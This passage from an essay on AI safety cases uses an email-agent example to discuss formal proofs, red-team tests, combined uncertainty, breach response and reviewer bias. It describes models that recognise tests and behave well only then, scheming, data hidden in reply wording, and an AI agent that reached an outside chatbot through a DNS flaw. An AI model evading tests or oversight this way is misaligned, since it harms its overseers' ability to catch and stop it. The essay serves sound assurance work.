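**The wording of the claim.** The words "any part" in the claim cover a price list pasted into a reply, which the earlier address check missed. The strongest defeater is that the claim may leave out a harm the company fears more. The trick with the supplier's false bank details, for instance, wouldn't break the claim, and testing can't change that. The company has to list the harms that the claim leaves out and show what prevents each one. It could, for example, require accounts staff to phone a supplier on a number they already have before changing its bank details.

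The developer proves that the software enforces the rule about sessions whatever the model outputs. The proof could still fail in practice if a file can leave by a route that the theorem doesn't cover. For example, a session that has opened the drive might accept a stranger's calendar invitation and paste the price list into the note sent with the acceptance. Listing every such route is difficult, so it is better for the network to block all outgoing traffic except what passes through the verified mail server. Reviewers then have only one rule to check. Someone who didn't write the theorem should also check that it defines "send" and "protected file" the way the company understands them.

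**Attack tests with planted weaknesses.** Testers look for routes of attack that everyone has overlooked, and an independent person hides flaws in some of the copies they test. The most serious doubt about these tests is that the planted flaws may be easier to find than the real ones. The planter can reduce this doubt by using flaws that earlier versions of the software had, especially those that took longest to find, and by reporting results by difficulty. If the testers find all six easy flaws but only one of four hard ones, their failure to find a real flaw is good evidence that no easy flaw remains, but poor evidence about hard ones.

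The developer freezes the system, and other companies train new AI attackers against it. These attackers should look for ways to change the approved list, carry information from one session to another, or get data past the network's block. They don't need to focus on fooling the model, because the case already assumes that someone can. The strongest objection is that next year's attackers will be better than these, and no test can fully answer it. An expiry date limits how much attackers can improve while the claim stands, and the developer has to rely on the proof to cover whatever improvement remains.

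An outside team reruns the proof checker itself, which takes few resources, and then carries out its own attacks. To confirm that it examined the same system that handles the company's mail, the team needs a fingerprint of the running system that covers the program, the network settings and the approved list. It should also choose its own attackers and planted flaws, because repeating the developer's tests exactly can catch a false report but will miss whatever the developer missed.

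### How doubts combine

For the proof to protect the company, five things have to be true. The claim must cover the harm that matters, the theorem must express the claim, the assumptions about the network must hold, the approved list must be correct, and the running software must be the software in the proof. If an outsider is 95% sure of each, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all five are true is

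$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

An outsider who finds every step convincing should therefore be only about 77% sure of the whole argument. If the doubts are not independent, that figure could be anywhere from 75% to 95%, so assuming independence makes little difference to the worst case. To be 99% sure of the whole argument, the outsider would need to be about 99.8% sure of each step.

Adding a second line of protection can help much more than making small improvements to the first. Suppose another company supplies a separate gateway that also checks every outgoing message, and the outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that this gateway has a flaw. If the two systems fail independently, the chance that both are flawed is 0.23 × 0.20, or about 4.6%.

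But the two systems may share a flaw. Both might use the same software library to read email addresses, or take their approved addresses from a list that an attacker can edit. If there is a 10% chance of such a flaw, and the doubts about each system are otherwise the same as before, the chance that both fail rises to about 14%. Adding a third gateway that would share any such flaw could not bring the chance that all of them fail below 10%. A superhuman attacker would have good reason to look for shared flaws first, because finding one would let it defeat every layer.

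*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives an example of a second line that does help. Its worked case starts from an argument by Google DeepMind that a model isn't capable enough to cause harm by scheming, meaning secretly pursuing goals of its own. Many of the defeaters in the case would defeat that argument if it stood alone. They matter less once the case also relies on oversight and other controls, which could prevent harm even if the model were more capable than its developer thought.

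Different pieces of evidence can also share a weakness. A model that recognises when it is being tested makes repeated campaigns less informative, and Kaur points out that combining different kinds of test doesn't remove this limit. If human testers, AI attackers and auditors each missed an unsafe model 10% of the time, and a safe model always passed, three clean results would give a likelihood ratio of 0.001, provided the tests were independent. But if one unsafe model in 20 recognises all three tests and behaves well throughout, the ratio can't fall below 0.05. The proof about the mail server holds however the model behaves, so combining proof with testing is better than combining two kinds of test.

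The 95% figures here are invented, and nobody knows how to measure the chance that a theorem expresses what a company meant. *Defeater Cards* warns that people can manipulate such numbers to make a case look rigorous. Such estimates are more useful for finding the step that most needs work than for calculating an overall probability.

### Finding and repairing breaches in time

A developer that can't show that breaches are impossible may make the weaker claim that it will find and repair them before they cause serious harm. Clymer and colleagues include this claim in their case. They simulated what would happen if someone released a universal jailbreak and all the safeguards suddenly stopped working. With their example figures, the risk took three months to pass the threshold, because a novice's project takes a long time. The imaginary developer promises to respond within one month by improving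 the safeguards or, if that fails, by restricting access to the assistant. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak allowed someone to cause large-scale harm in days, and they do not solve that problem.

The claim holds only if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{stop}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

OpenAI has published figures for such a response. 日本時事新聞 reports that on 20 September 2026 an AI agent in training used a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. The company's new stopping system, described in OpenAI's *Control Room*, halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. That shortens the last step, but most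 of the delay in September came between the start of the investigation and the halt, and some of that time may have been spent deciding. OpenAI now stops a job automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, so nobody has to decide in that case.

For the mail agent, even 35 seconds is too long. An email takes a second or two to send, and the company can't recall a price list that a competitor has read. Finding and repairing breaches therefore can't support the claim that no file will get out, though it can support a claim about large thefts. If the drive holds 50,000 files and the network lets out no more than 20 a day, copying everything would take almost seven years, leaving plenty of time to notice. The limit helps less if the attacker knows which files are most valuable and takes those first.

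A superhuman attacker can defeat the fallback by acting too fast for anyone to respond. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* lists this as a defeater of its own case, rates it high and marks it unresolved. An attacker can also avoid notice, for instance by hiding stolen information in the wording of ordinary replies, so that repairs never start.

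Even a developer that notices every breach immediately can leave its system open to attack most of the time if attackers find weaknesses faster than it can repair them. Suppose each repair takes seven days. If a human attacker needs 90 days after each repair to find the next weakness, the system is open for seven days in every 97, or about 7% of the time. If an AI attacker needs three days, the system is open for seven days in every ten. An attacker that has saved up several weaknesses can use the next one as soon as the last is repaired.

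Switching the agent off is faster than repairing it and works against weaknesses that nobody yet understands. But the company has to be able to answer its mail without the agent. Otherwise, managers will hesitate to switch it off when an alarm might be false, and a capable attacker could raise false alarms until the managers stop responding.

### Confirmation bias

In September 2006, a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, but the people who prepared it missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that they had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some thirty years, and had treated the safety case largely as paperwork.

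Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that safety cases encourage bias. People who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will interpret ambiguous results in its favour. She thinks they should try to show that it is unsafe instead.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) accepts that writing a safety case is a form of motivated reasoning. Even an honest developer that wants to show its model can't carry out cyberattacks, for example, may choose test tasks that are unlikely to bring out that ability. The mail agent's developer might also, without being dishonest, plant flaws that it already knows its testers can find.

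Defenders of safety cases reply that independent people should attack the argument. *Assurance 2.0* suggests writing a counter-case, a full safety case for the opposite of the top claim. Someone would have to argue, with the best evidence they can gather, that a message can get a protected file out. The paper also notes that outside reviewers usually arrive near the end, when changing the design is expensive.

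Outside reviewers have examined Google DeepMind's argument about scheming. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that DeepMind had listed important defeaters (reasons the argument might fail) but maintained that the case would hold in the near future. The company had not analysed how much confidence each claim needed. The reviewers argue that nobody can accept the remaining risk while defeaters are unanswered. They recommend that reviewers identify the weakest parts of a case before reading the developer's opinion, so that it doesn't influence theirs. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) also recommends that AI developers rethink their safety cases, using methods from industries that have written them for longer.

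However, formal independence isn't enough. Haddon-Cave criticised the Nimrod project's independent adviser for endorsing the work without examining it properly. A challenger should therefore gain something, such as a bounty, for finding a flaw in the argument, and lose nothing by delaying a release. The company that buys the mail agent could choose the challenger, and the developer could pay the fee into a fund beforehand.

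Defenders of safety cases can also fix the conditions for withdrawal in advance. Kaur recommends that developers register their decision criteria before testing, so that they can't reinterpret a bad result afterwards. The mail agent's developer could agree to withdraw its claim if any of these things happened:

- an unlisted address receives any part of a protected file;
- someone shows that one of the proof's assumptions is false, even if no file has left;
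- the testers miss more than one of ten planted flaws;
- the running system doesn't match the fingerprint of the audited one;
- 30 June passes without a new round of tests.

Withdrawal must also have a consequence. The agent could lose access to the drive the same day and regain it only when the challenger accepts a revised case. Ordinary software can enforce the expiry date and the fingerprint check automatically. The other conditions need a judge, and the two sides should name one before the agent goes on sale, while neither knows which side the evidence will favour.
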